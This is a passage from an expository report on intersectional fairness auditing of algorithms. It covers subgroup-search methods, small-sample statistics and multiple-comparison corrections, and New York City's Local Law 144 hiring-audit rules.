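Kearns and colleagues also used the search to train fairer models. They set up training as a game between two algorithms, a learner and an auditor. In each round, the learner chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of error and unfairness penalties. The auditor finds the group with the highest score and adds a penalty for it if the score exceeds the tolerance. Treating one group more fairly can make the treatment of another worse, so the game runs for thousands of rounds. The final system picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each case, so two identical people can get different decisions.

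One version of the game provably approaches the most accurate fair system in a polynomial number of steps if both players can solve their prediction problems perfectly. In their experiments, Kearns and colleagues used a simpler version called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, and both players used ordinary linear regression for their prediction problems.

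The data described 1,994 US communities, with 122 features each. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. Eighteen of the features counted as protected, mostly racial statistics such as the share of Black residents, average income by race and the racial makeup of the police. The auditor searched all the groups that a weighted sum of these 18 features could define, and compared their false positive rates.

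Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The trained systems ranged from 12% error with an unfairness score of 0.025, which corresponds to about 50 of the 1,994 communities, to 21% error with a score of zero. A trivial classifier that labelled every community low-crime would have an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the score from 0.025 to zero therefore halved the model's advantage over the trivial classifier, though there were many options in between.

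These results show that the method can work on real data, but they are weak evidence of how it would affect people, because the "groups" were sets of communities. A group defined by a weighted sum of 18 statistics may also have no description that anyone would recognise. Kearns and colleagues measured error and fairness on the training data, so the results on new communities could be worse.

### The same idea for predicted probabilities

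Many risk tools output a probability rather than a decision. Such a tool is calibrated if about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently at about the same time, requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection, as well as overall.

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 defendants a 30% risk of reoffending, and 300 do reoffend. The tool is well calibrated for the 1,000 as a whole, but if 100 of them are young women, of whom only 10 reoffend, it overstates young women's risk threefold. According to Kearns and colleagues, the algorithm for learning a multicalibrated predictor depends on agnostic learning, as their own algorithm does, so it has the same worst-case difficulty.

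Meeting this standard will not generally equalise false positive rates when groups have different base rates, so a tester must still choose which kind of fairness to test for.

### Ratios that ignore group size

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proposed a measure that gives small groups full weight. Differential fairness compares every pair of intersectional groups and limits the ratio between their rates:

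e^−ε ≤ (rate in group *i*) ÷ (rate in group *j*) ≤ e^ε

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stricter the limit. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, since e^−0.22 is about 0.8. The limit applies to both selection and rejection rates, so it catches gaps in rejection rates that the impact ratio misses.

In *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos break measures of bias into a few choices. These choices separate Kearns and colleagues' measure from differential fairness, the measure used by Foulds and colleagues. Kearns and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, take the difference and weight it by the group's size. Foulds and colleagues compare groups with each other, take the ratio and keep the worst one. The employer who hires no Black women scores 0.0098 on Kearns and colleagues' measure and passes, but fails differential fairness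 at any value of ε because the ratio is zero.

A small cell can also easily produce a ratio of zero by chance. If it contains three applicants and the employer hires none of them, the measured disparity is infinite. Foulds and colleagues therefore smooth the estimates, in effect adding imaginary applicants to each cell. Adding one hired and one rejected applicant to the cell of three gives an estimated hiring rate of 1/5, or 20%. Adding a tenth of an applicant to each side gives about 3%. Compared with a group hired at 50%, the ratios are 0.4 and about 0.06. Němeček and colleagues point out that with many protected attributes, the smoothing constant determines the result.

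### Newer searches

Researchers have since developed other ways to search for groups and, in separate work, for individual inputs that a model treats unfairly. Any search through thousands of groups will find some gaps that are due to chance, so *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) treats auditing as testing many hypotheses at once.

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) introduces Conditional Bias Scan, a subgroup search that takes chance into account. The tester picks a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a fairness measure. A statistical model then uses similar people outside the class to estimate each member's expected result if membership made no difference. The scan searches for the subgroup whose actual results depart most from these estimates. It improves the subgroup's definition one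 attribute at a time and restarts from many random points to avoid missing a subgroup with a higher score. Finally, a permutation test compares the winning subgroup's score with the highest scores the search would produce if there were no bias.

The scan can define groups by circumstances, such as the type of charge, as well as by protected attributes. It also helps that the scan compares like with like, for example Black men with other men rather than with the whole population. But the comparison is only as good as the model that supplies the expected results.

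Boxer and colleagues tested the scan by planting bias in random subgroups of 100 partly artificial datasets, then measuring how closely the group it found matched the biased one. The scan was more accurate than Multiaccuracy Boost and GerryFair, the software version of Kearns and colleagues' auditor. The advantage largely disappeared when the bias affected the whole protected class. The test probably favoured the scan somewhat, because the bias was planted in groups defined by attribute values, the kind the scan looks for.

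Boxer and colleagues also ran the scan on COMPAS, a risk tool that US judges use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black defendants and 20% of others as high risk. The scan identified Black men as the group with the most significant disparity, at 44% compared with 19% for other men. This gap of 25 percentage points is slightly wider than the 22 points found by a test on race alone. When they instead tested whether defendants with the same risk score reoffended equally often, they found no significant bias against Black defendants.

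The results for age are a better argument for searching. COMPAS was well calibrated for older and younger defendants overall. But among men with at most five prior offences, those aged 25 and over reoffended less often than younger men with similar scores. COMPAS therefore overstated the older men's risk relative to the younger men's, which is the sort of failure that multicalibration rules out. Testers could easily miss it, since few would think to combine age, sex and that range of prior offences. In the version of their paper published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2026) also report significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German credit data.

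An auditor can train a generative model to propose groups instead of searching for them. In *Intersectional Unfairness Discovery* (2024), Xu, Chen and colleagues trained a network to produce combinations of attributes like those in the data, and a second model to estimate the error on each combination. They then adjusted the first network to favour combinations with high estimated error. They tested this on about 200,000 face photographs with 20 yes-or-no attributes (roughly a million possible combinations), and on online comments labelled with 25 attributes such as religion, race and disability (about 34 million). The network found many more high-error combinations than a search based on decision trees, including some held out of its training data.

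High error alone does not establish unfair treatment, because some combinations may be harder to classify. There are also about five times as many possible combinations as photographs, so many combinations have no photographs and others presumably have very few. For combinations absent from the data, Xu and colleagues wrote prompts for the language model LLaMA and the image generator Midjourney, which often produced biased text and pictures. This approach is a useful source of ideas for adversarial fairness probes, but biased output from LLaMA and Midjourney does not confirm that the original classifier would treat those groups badly.

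Fast searches may miss the worst-treated group. Němeček and colleagues address this by expressing the search as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Here those variables record which attribute values define the group. A commercial solver can then find the highest-scoring group and prove that no other group scores higher. The problem is still intractable in the worst case, but solvers are now fast enough for many real problems.

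They also show that the group that scores highest on Kearns and colleagues' measure is the one whose share of accepted people differs most from its share of rejected people. In the example with 400 applicants, Black women are 20% of those the employer selected and 30% of those it rejected. This 10-point difference is easier to explain to a non-specialist than a score of 0.025.

Němeček and colleagues compared their method with GerryFair on five sets of 2018 census data from California, using samples of 50,000 people. They looked for disparities in the recorded outcomes, so the comparison tested the search methods, not a deployed system. For groups defined by combinations of attributes, their method found the worst group and proved that it was the worst. For groups defined by weighted sums, it often ran out of time before it could prove that a group was the worst, but it consistently found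 groups with notably higher scores than those GerryFair found. An audit using GerryFair could therefore miss a disparity large enough for the system to fail.

They then used the solver to train classifiers, adding a constraint whenever it found a group above the tolerance. At most 47 groups needed a constraint, even with up to 56 million possible groups, and accuracy fell only modestly. On new data the worst score often exceeded the tolerance, mostly by less than 50%. On one dataset even the model trained without fairness constraints passed at 0.01, so they tightened the tolerance to 0.005. Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the tolerance the tester chooses.

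### Which groups should count

Better algorithms cannot settle which groups deserve protection, or how small a group must be before it can be left out of a test. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue that the small size of intersectional groups creates moral as well as statistical difficulties. They set out criteria for a good solution and use them to evaluate their own proposal, which uses simple hypothesis tests.

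Weighting by size mixes the two kinds of difficulty together. The statistical reason for it is that small samples are unreliable, but a small sample can sometimes be decisive. If each of the 20 Black women in the earlier example had a 50% chance of being hired, the chance that none of them would be hired is about one in a million. The employer still passes under this measure because 20 people are a small part of the total. Discounting the result for that reason is a judgement about how much harm to a few people matters, and it needs a moral defence.

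The philosopher Youjin Kong objects to the whole approach in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). She argues that researchers have reduced intersectionality to combinations of attributes, when its real subject is how racism, sexism and other forms of oppression work together. A search might show that a face classifier does worst on Black women, but not that the training data contained few of their faces, or how the habits of the people who collected the images and the makeup of the companies that used them led to that shortage.

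Defenders of subgroup search can accept this and reply that a test can be useful without explaining a disparity. The companies named in the Gender Shades study greatly reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women within months. Kong regards such corrections as a step forward, but calls equalising error rates a "band-aid solution" if the system that produced them stays in place. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much such corrections achieve.

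Kong also presents a dilemma about where to stop dividing people. A hiring algorithm might, for example, favour Asian men who hold work visas and went to East Coast universities over Asian men who are US citizens and went to West Coast universities. Testers would have to decide whether the second group counts as protected. If every difference counts, they will keep dividing until they are comparing individuals. If they stop earlier, they have to choose which groups to leave out, which Kong considers another form of fairness gerrymandering. Kong also objects to stopping when a group has too little data, because a group may be rare in the data as a result of the oppression it has suffered.

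Using only the attributes that the law protects would end the regress, but Kong objects that the law changes, and that sexual orientation and gender identity gained protection only recently. Although a legal list can be incomplete, a tester can add to it and give reasons, as legislators do, so the choice of attributes need not be arbitrary. Once the tester has chosen the attributes, a search is also harder to manipulate than a list of named groups, because nobody can quietly leave out an inconvenient combination.

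The objection about small groups is harder to answer. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting such groups makes the technical approach inadequate for mitigating intersectional bias, but see value in checking every group that the data allow. That seems right but incomplete. Although none of the measures above requires it, a tester could also list the groups that were too small to judge and report them as untested instead of counting them as passes.

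Some groups never appear in the data. Kong cites the example of Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans writer. Airport body scanners require the operator to press a button for "male" or "female", and they flag Costanza-Chock's body as anomalous either way. No search of the scanners' records could find a high false alarm rate for nonbinary people, because the records have no such category. Testers would have to learn about the problem another way, such as by asking passengers, and then collect new data.

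Finally, Kong denies that equal rates amount to fairness. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme, which admits a third of each group. The new class has ten white men and one Black woman, in a field where Black women are already very rare. Kong argues that fairness may require admitting two of the three women, or all of them. A subgroup search would report either choice as a disparity. Defenders of subgroup search can reply that a disparity is a reason to ask for a justification, and that undoing past exclusion might be one. They can also search for unequal error rates instead of unequal selection rates, though this helps only if they can determine which applicants the programme should have admitted.

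More broadly, Kong proposes asking what a system is for before asking whether its errors are equal. A tool that predicts reoffending could have equal false positive rates whether it helps decide whom to jail or who needs housing or addiction treatment. Boxer and colleagues reach a partly similar view in their paper on COMPAS. They warn against treating correction of the model as the main remedy for the biases that such audits uncover, and they endorse exploring larger policy changes.

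## Small groups: how much data a finding needs

When an employer hires half of its other applicants but none of 20 Black women, chance is not a plausible explanation. Most results from small groups are less clear. If the employer had hired 8 of the 20, the gap could be due to chance, because an employer that gave the women the same 50% chance as other applicants would still hire 8 or fewer about a quarter of the time.

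A sample contains only some of the possible cases, so its rate can differ from the true underlying rate. This difference is called sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p among n people. The standard error is about 11 percentage points for 8 of 20 people and about 5 for 40 of 100. Halving it takes four times as many people.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured rate. If testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate of 40 out of 100, the interval runs from about 30% to 50%. For 8 out of 20, which is the same rate, it runs from about 19% to 61%, which is compatible with either severe discrimination or favourable treatment.

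A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups' true rates were equal. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In the earlier table of 400 applicants, the employer selected 40 of 100 Black women and 60 of 100 Black men. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. If the numbers were 4 of 10 and 6 of 10, it would do so about half the time.

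The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. If an employer selects from two groups of 20 and every applicant has a 50% chance of being selected, the lower selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one about 46% of the time.

### How large a group must be

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a disparity of a given size if it exists. Testers usually aim for 80%. To detect the difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%, the number of people needed in each group is

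(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If an intersectional group makes up 1% of applicants, a sample needs about 38,500 applicants to include 385 of its members. Fewer are needed if the tester compares the group with all other applicants, because that much larger group adds almost no sampling error. About 190 members are then enough, which takes a sample of about 19,000. Testers who can recruit people directly, as the National Physical Laboratory's dataset allowed, need only find enough people for the group itself. Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

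With 100 people in each group, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. With 20 in each, the chance is about 10%, and the observed gap must be at least 31 points to count as significant, so any significant result will exaggerate the true gap at least threefold.

Finding no errors in a small group also proves little. If a system has a true error rate of 9.5%, it will make no errors on 30 people about 5% of the time, so 30 correct results cannot rule out an error rate near 10%. As a rule of thumb, zero errors among n people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. Idemia's face recognition algorithm produced no false matches for the 60 Black women in the UK test when its threshold was in the right range. That result alone is compatible with a false match for as many as 5% of Black women, though the wide margin between true and false scores is further evidence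 in the algorithm's favour.

### False alarms across many groups

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in about one in 20 fair comparisons. If a tester checks 80 intersectional groups and the system treats them all fairly, about four will look unfairly treated. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 80 groups, each needs a p-value below 0.05/80, or 0.000625. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. But a test that had 80% power at the 5% level has only about 27% at 0.000625. Restoring 80% power takes about 890 people per group instead of 385. A search over thousands of subgroups needs a far stricter threshold.

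The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ensures that, on average, no more than 5% of the groups flagged are false alarms, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05/80, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The last p-value within its limit counts as a finding, together with every smaller one. Suppose the five smallest values are 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0018, 0.0024 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags one group and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, while testing without a correction would flag five.

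The cost of each rule is clearer in a case with some real disparities. Suppose that 10 of the 80 groups have a real gap, and that each test has 80% power at the 5% level. With independent tests, the average results would be roughly these:

| Rule | Real disparities found | Real disparities missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4 | 6 | 0.2 |
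| Bonferroni | 3 | 7 | under 0.1 |

Both corrections miss more than half of the real disparities. A tester choosing groups for a closer look might reasonably accept the extra false alarms, but someone about to accuse a company of discrimination should not.

The result for a small group also depends on who has to prove what. If the tester assumes that the system is fair until the data show otherwise, small groups will usually pass. If a developer has to show that the error rate in every group is below 5%, any group with fewer than 59 people will fail, even if the system makes no errors. Himmelreich and colleagues propose hypothesis tests that define fairness as good enough performance for each group instead of equal performance. The tests must account for multiple comparisons when groups overlap, as women and Black women do.

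### Choosing the test by group size

The usual formulas for confidence intervals and p-values assume that sampling error follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation in small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses different methods for different group sizes. It counts the people selected and rejected, both in the group and among everyone else, and uses the normal approximation if all four counts are at least 30.

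If any count is lower, the procedure makes a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about the rates, called a prior, and updates it with the counts. The default prior treats every selection rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one selected and one rejected person to the group. The procedure then draws many pairs of rates from the updated estimate, computes the gap for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, it reports a disparity.

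A group of two people shows why the switch matters. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One test set contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "other", and the model predicted a high income for neither. The normal approximation put the gap between −20.4 and −19.2 percentage points, which is far too precise for two people. It estimates the variance for a group as p(1 − p)/n, which is zero when the model selects nobody in the group, however small the group is. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gave the same narrow interval. The Bayesian range ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points, correctly reflecting how little two people can reveal about the gap.

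The procedure reported 1,097 disparities over 20 random divisions of the census data. When Ferrara and colleagues used the normal approximation for almost every group, it reported 1,159, and most of the extra 62 were probably false alarms. They also compared the procedure with a fixed rule that flags any gap above ten points. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed rule's result varied with how they divided the data, while their test consistently found too little evidence to report a disparity. In the census data, their test detected a gap in a large group that the fixed rule missed because the gap was below ten points.

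They also worked out how much data the test needs to report that a group is disadvantaged. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten must include at least six rejections. If it rejects half, the group must include at least nine. If it rejects 90%, the test cannot show a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the system rejects them all. The employer who hires none of 20 Black women and half of everyone else clearly fails this test, but could pass the size-weighted measure that Kearns and colleagues proposed.

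The method gives usable answers for small groups by relying on the prior. For the two girls, Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data. The top of the range fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7, depending on how much weight they gave the prior, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the analyst's choice of prior. The default prior also skews results, because it pulls small groups' estimated selection rates towards 50%. In the first example above, a fair system would reject six or more of the ten about 4.7% of the time, nearly twice the 2.5% that a two-sided 5% test should allow in that direction. When a system rejects most people, the default prior instead makes a disadvantage harder to detect. The procedure also tests each group separately without correcting for the number of groups.

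### Borrowing strength from related groups

A tester can also use data about similar people to improve an estimate. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, did this with US hospital records of diabetes patients. One sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Race, age and sex divided the sample into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people.

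Their method first computes the ordinary rate for each group, then fits a regression model to predict these rates from race, age, sex, the exact combination of the three, and average clinical details such as earlier hospital stays. Larger groups count for more in the fit, and a penalty favors models that rely on fewer features. The model reproduces the original rates if there is no penalty and gives every group the same rate if the penalty is very large. The method chooses a penalty between these extremes by testing which one best predicts held-out data.

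The effect is easiest to see in a simpler method called empirical Bayes, which pulls each group's rate towards the average:

estimate = average + [τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)] × (group's rate − average)

Here σ is the group's standard error and τ is the typical spread of true rates between groups. Suppose the average selection rate is 20%, τ is 5 points, and a group of 25 people has a measured rate of 40%. With a standard error of 8 points, its estimate is 25.6%. A group of 2,500 with the same measured rate would have a standard error of 0.8 points and an estimate of 39.5%.

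Herlihy and colleagues could check the accuracy of their estimates because they drew their samples from a larger set of 73,988 admissions, for which they knew the true rates. Their regression and empirical Bayes were both much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. This gain is useful but equivalent to increasing the sample by only about half. For false negative rates, the intervals stayed so wide that the researchers concluded they had too little data, not that the groups had equal rates.

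This precision depends on related groups having similar rates. That assumption fails when one combination is treated much worse than its single attributes would suggest, which is what intersectional testing is meant to find. If the group of 25 really has a rate of 40%, an estimate of 25.6% hides most of its difference from the average. The regression includes a separate term for each combination, so it can recover the difference as the group grows, but a small group may never have enough data for this.

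Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether the combination of race and sex affects error rates in five commercial speech recognition systems beyond the separate effects of each. The data contained 4,282 recordings from 105 people. When the researchers treated each recording as independent, they found this additional effect. When they averaged the error rates for each speaker, race and sex still mattered separately, but the evidence for the additional effect disappeared. The second analysis is sounder because many recordings of one person provide little information about other people in the same group.

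### Estimating combinations from single attributes

A third approach avoids measuring small groups by using single-attribute results to estimate how unfair a system could be to combinations. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, proved that the worst ratios multiply if the attributes are independent of one another both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. If the impact ratio is 0.9 for sex and 0.9 for race, the worst ratio for any combination is then no lower than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

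These conditions rarely hold. Race and sex are independent among the 400 applicants in the table, because each combination contains 100 people. They are not independent among the 200 people selected, because the employer chose 60 Black men and only 40 Black women. Both single-attribute ratios are 1.0, so multiplying them gives 1.0, but the true ratio for Black women is 0.67.

Molina and Loiseau therefore derived a more general bound, which gets looser the further the attributes are from being independent. Estimating it takes far less data than estimating the group rates, because its accuracy depends on the size of the whole sample rather than the number of people in each group. But the bound applies only to a chosen share of random comparisons between groups. For 90% of comparisons in the table of 400 applicants, it guarantees that the ratio is at least about 0.17. The actual minimum is 0.67,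 so this guarantee is not very informative. The 10% of comparisons that the bound doesn't cover could include every comparison involving a small group.

Molina and Loiseau tested these ideas on about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census, using sets of eight protected attributes and a model that predicted poverty. With samples of up to 2,000 people, adding the single-attribute disparities on a logarithmic scale (equivalent to multiplying the ratios) gave a reasonably close estimate, on average, of the worst intersectional disparity. Measuring some attributes jointly, where the sample was large enough, improved the estimate. The guaranteed bounds were loose, and Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that they are "not very effective". At 2,000 people, a Bayesian estimate based on the small groups themselves depended mostly on the prior and barely changed with the true disparity.

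The approximation fails when disparities cancel out. Molina and Loiseau also generated artificial populations with ten attributes and a random decision rate for each combination. The differences averaged out within each attribute, so the approximation was close to zero however unfair the worst combination was. The approximation may be a sensible first estimate for a dataset with many attributes, but a low value does not show that a system is fair.

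### Training a model on gaps that may be noise

Sampling error matters even more when developers use measured disparities to correct a model. The method in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and many later ones penalize unfairness during training. If the measured gap in a small group is mostly chance, the model may learn to close it in the training data without treating group members outside that data any better.

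*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this fairness overfitting. The "resolution limit" is the point at which a group is so small that the uncertainty about its disparity exceeds the disparity itself. The paper proposes counting only the part of a gap above its margin of error. A 20-point gap with a confidence interval from 6 to 34 points, for example, has a "significant excess" of 6 points. If the interval includes zero, the significant excess is zero and the disparity is uncertified.

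Its training method, SAFER, applies the same idea. During training, SAFER estimates how strong the evidence is for each group's gap and applies its main penalty only to the part above a significance threshold. A second, much weaker penalty applies to all gaps regardless of the evidence.

The clearest evidence of overfitting comes from artificial data with one large group and 34 small ones. In 24 of the small groups, qualified people had a 70% chance of selection, compared with 85% in the large group. Twelve of these groups had only about six qualified people each in the training data. Their average measured gaps, in percentage points, were as follows:

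| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| Penalty on every measured gap | 9.5 | 16.3 |
| SAFER | 8.7 | 12.9 |

Penalising every gap narrowed the gaps by 9 points on the training data but by fewer than 4 on new data, so most of the apparent improvement was noise. SAFER did better at a similar level of predictive accuracy, even though the evidence in most of these groups was too weak to trigger its main penalty. One likely reason is that all the disadvantaged groups had the same built-in problem, so correcting the larger ones also helped the smaller ones. A small group with a problem of its own would not benefit in this way. Certified disparities at matched accuracy showed no statistically significant differences between the methods, so the paper describes this evidence as directional.

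On a German credit dataset with 500 training examples and about 32 groups, almost no disparity could be certified, so SAFER left the model's predictions nearly unchanged at moderate penalty strengths. Without the significance threshold, the same penalties made the predictions about as poor as giving every applicant a 50% chance of good credit. The threshold therefore kept SAFER from making predictions much worse to correct gaps that might not exist. On the COMPAS data, where most groups had certifiable gaps, removing the threshold made no difference.

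SAFER can therefore leave a real disparity uncorrected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports that, in the artificial data, a true gap of 15 points was large enough to certify in only 9% of cases when a group had about five qualified people, barely more often than for groups with no gap at all. The rate rose to about half with 30 qualified people and 95% with 120. SAFER in effect treats an uncertified gap as probably absent, which is least safe for the smallest groups. Its threshold also isn't corrected for the number of groups.

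The paper recommends treating such groups as unresolved and publishing their measured gaps, confidence intervals and sizes, along with the smallest disparity the test could have detected. This would give readers more information than leaving very small categories out of the calculation, as New York City's hiring-audit law allows. Developers can then collect more data or pool related groups. If they suspect harm in a group too small for any test, the paper suggests examining how the system makes its decisions, which features it uses and the organisation's documented practices. In the General Motors case, the company's hiring record and its rule for layoffs were evidence of this kind, regardless of how few Black women worked there.

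## New York City's hiring-audit law and the ratios it requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools must hire an independent auditor every year and publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law shows how intersectional measures work in practice, when employers supply the data and have reasons to avoid publishing a low ratio.

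### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, if it substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits coverage to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. An employer that weighs a résumé score and an interview equally is therefore outside the law, but would be covered if it gave the score slightly more weight.

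The law covers a job only if it is at a New York City office at least part of the time, or is a remote job attached to one, according to DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It applies to screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is exempt. The audit must cover sex and race or ethnicity, but need not cover age, disability or any other protected attribute.

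The duty falls on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, worked for the employer or the vendor, or had a financial interest in either. Violations cost between $500 and $1,500 a day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool whatever the audit shows, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### The required table

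For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The rules include a worked example for a tool that screens résumés for several employers. The table below shows three of the example's seven racial categories, with the ratios recomputed from the counts.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
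| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Native American | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Native American men | 24 | 11 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

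Only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, and it would be 0.90 if 8 of them had been selected instead of 7. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between them and white men about 37% of the time. The evidence of a gap is stronger for Black men, even though their ratio of 0.81 passes the four-fifths rule. Chance alone would produce their gap only about 1.4% of the time, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

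The city's example also contains a mistake. Its table by race lists 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants as selected, an impact ratio of 0.97, but the combined rows for Hispanic men and women add up to 172 of 395, an impact ratio of 0.84. The table by race has 32 more selections but only 13 more applicants, so applicants left out of the combined rows can't explain the difference.

For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cutoff, however. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación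 and colleagues, 2025) counts this mismatch between the metric and how employers use the scores among the law's main weaknesses.

### The 2% rule

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate and the reason for the omission, so a reader can work out the ratio. In the example above, 2% is about 51 people, so the auditor could leave out the ratios for all three Native American rows, and the table would contain no ratio below 0.8.

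The DCWP added the exclusion after public comments because it was concerned that small samples would distort the results. But sampling error depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the pool. The rules' second example is a "culture fit" score for 168 applicants. One group has only four people, but the auditor has to report it because it makes up 2.4% of the data. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people to detect a ten-point gap. A minimum count, or a confidence interval beside each ratio, would address the problem more directly.

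Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found that published audits left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The auditor leaves applicants of unknown race or sex out of the calculations and reports only their number, which is 250 in the city's résumé example.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far such gaps could move a ratio. If *x* applicants have unknown demographics and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

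selected ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

If all 250 unknown applicants were Black women, which is an extreme assumption, and the rate for white men stayed the same, the ratio for Black women could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1.50 instead of the reported 0.88. If Black women make up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, about 16 people, the range is from just under 0.80 to 0.97, so the reported ratio is still not enough to tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

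Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half. As a result, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, and 28% could be under the proportional one. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps in records from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, where race was missing for about 60% of 3.4 million applicants and gender for 52%.

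DCWP bars auditors from using demographic data that is imputed or inferred by software, even to fill gaps. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) contrasts this with the federal EEO-1 workforce report, for which an employer may record an employee's race by observation.

Analysts do impute race in other settings, such as lending. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so regulators and researchers have estimated it from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies two census figures for each race: the share of people with the applicant's surname who are of that race, and the share of that race's population who live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and the neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans.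 The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

The method works best for surnames that are concentrated in one group, as many Hispanic and Asian surnames are. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so for them the result depends heavily on the address. The method works poorly for Native American and multiracial people, and a surname taken at marriage can lead to a wrong result.

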